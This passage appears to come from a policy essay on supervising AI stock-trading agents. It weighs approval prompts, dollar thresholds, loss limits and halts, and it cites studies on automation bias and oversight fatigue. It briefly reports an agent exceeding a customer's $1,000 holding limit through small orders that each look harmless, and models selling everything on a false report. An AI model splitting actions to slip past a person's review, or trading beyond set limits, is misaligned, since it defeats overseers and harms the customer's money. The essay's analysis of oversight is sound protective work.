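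In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the action looked harmless on its own and broke the instruction only when combined with earlier steps. The same thing happened when our customer's agent bought $1,000 of the pump maker's shares ten mornings in a row. If the customer had seen only "Buy 25 shares at $40", she might have approved every order. She would have been more likely to object to "This raises your holding to $2,000, and you asked for no more than $1,000."

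Real customers may do worse than these volunteers, who made only 12 decisions each and saw so many bad requests that they had reason to stay alert. Customers may also rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. The size of this effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

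In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They often missed hidden defects while feeling highly confident, but readily noticed when a test visibly failed. An unwise share purchase is more like a hidden defect because the order goes through without an error message, so a confident supervisor could still miss it.

People don't always defer to AI about money. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees received AI-generated advice on a hypothetical pension portfolio. Of the 81 percent who changed their choices, nearly all moved towards the advice, but only about halfway. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 27 bankers at a German savings bank had the final say over AI advice on personal loans. Their recommendations differed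 from the AI's 30 percent of the time but weren't measurably more accurate.

In both experiments, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's. A customer approving an agent's order usually hasn't made her own choice first, so she has less to compare the order with.

Some people turn approval off when an agent asks for it frequently. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the agent was acting with automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

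Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But people disagree about which actions those are. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A dollar threshold avoids this problem. Our customer could approve orders above $500 and leave smaller ones to the hard limits.

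Brokers could also test the people who approve an agent's trades. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests tracking how quickly people approve requests and how often they change or refuse them. It also suggests planting wrong proposals, which software blocks before they do harm. If a customer approves everything, her agent is in practice trading unattended and should have the tighter limits set for unattended agents.

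### One broker's limits, false halts and delay

A broker can apply a customer's company limit across all her accounts there, but not to her accounts at other brokers. The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders from different brokers but can't reject them. For now, the simplest limit that works across brokers is the amount of money she puts into each account, as long as no broker lets the agent borrow.

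False halts do the investor little harm if her agent trades once a day. The freeze that prevented the simulated crashes sometimes stopped trading in calm markets too, but only for ten minutes. A halt does more harm if it comes between two linked trades, such as after the agent has sold one company's shares and before it has bought another's. A loss limit that only she can lift can also keep the agent from buying for weeks if she is on vacation. These agents haven't shown that they can pick shares, so the missed purchases probably cost her nothing on average.

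Approval also delays orders, mostly because the customer may take a while to notice the request. For purchases, a limit order caps the price she pays despite the delay. Delay is more dangerous for sales because the price may keep falling while the order waits. If she required approval only for purchases, the agent could sell everything because of a false report, as the models often did in the headline tests.

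### Objections to gating

Professional traders have to use hard limits too. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total, partly because some of its limits were missing or too loose. Small investors could still complain that limits deny them tools that professionals have, since limits on borrowing and short selling put an unattended retail agent at a disadvantage to a hedge fund. The agent's owner can still apply to borrow or sell short herself.

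Idle cash may cost her more. Under the illustrative limits, an unattended agent can hold only $3,000 of shares in a $10,000 account. If the other $7,000 had been in SPY instead of cash, it would have earned about $850 from January to November 2026, but lost about $1,300 in 2022. She can keep less in cash by giving the agent a smaller account and holding an index fund herself.

Strict limits might also push customers to unregulated venues. No published study appears to have measured this for trading agents, but the reports about file agents show that people switch off controls they find annoying. Customers who leave may well do worse, since the agents that Barton and colleagues studied used heavy leverage on cryptocurrency, and most of the active accounts in one group lost money. A ban on outside agents seems more likely to drive customers away than a $500 order cap, because customers who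 want such an agent would have to go elsewhere.

There is better evidence for the objection that safeguards give false comfort. Yang and colleagues found that bank customers followed AI advice more closely when a banker had taken part, largely because the banker's involvement reassured them and not because they expected better advice. The customers earned more as a result, but the same reassurance could make people follow bad advice.

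A loss limit could similarly encourage a customer to put more money into her agent's account. With a 10 percent drawdown limit, doubling the deposit from $10,000 to $20,000 doubles the loss at which the agent stops, from $1,000 to $2,000. Nobody appears to have tested whether customers react this way. Brokers could make the risk clearer by showing the largest possible loss beside each limit. For the unattended agent, the screen would show that a $500 loss limit still allows a loss of $3,500.
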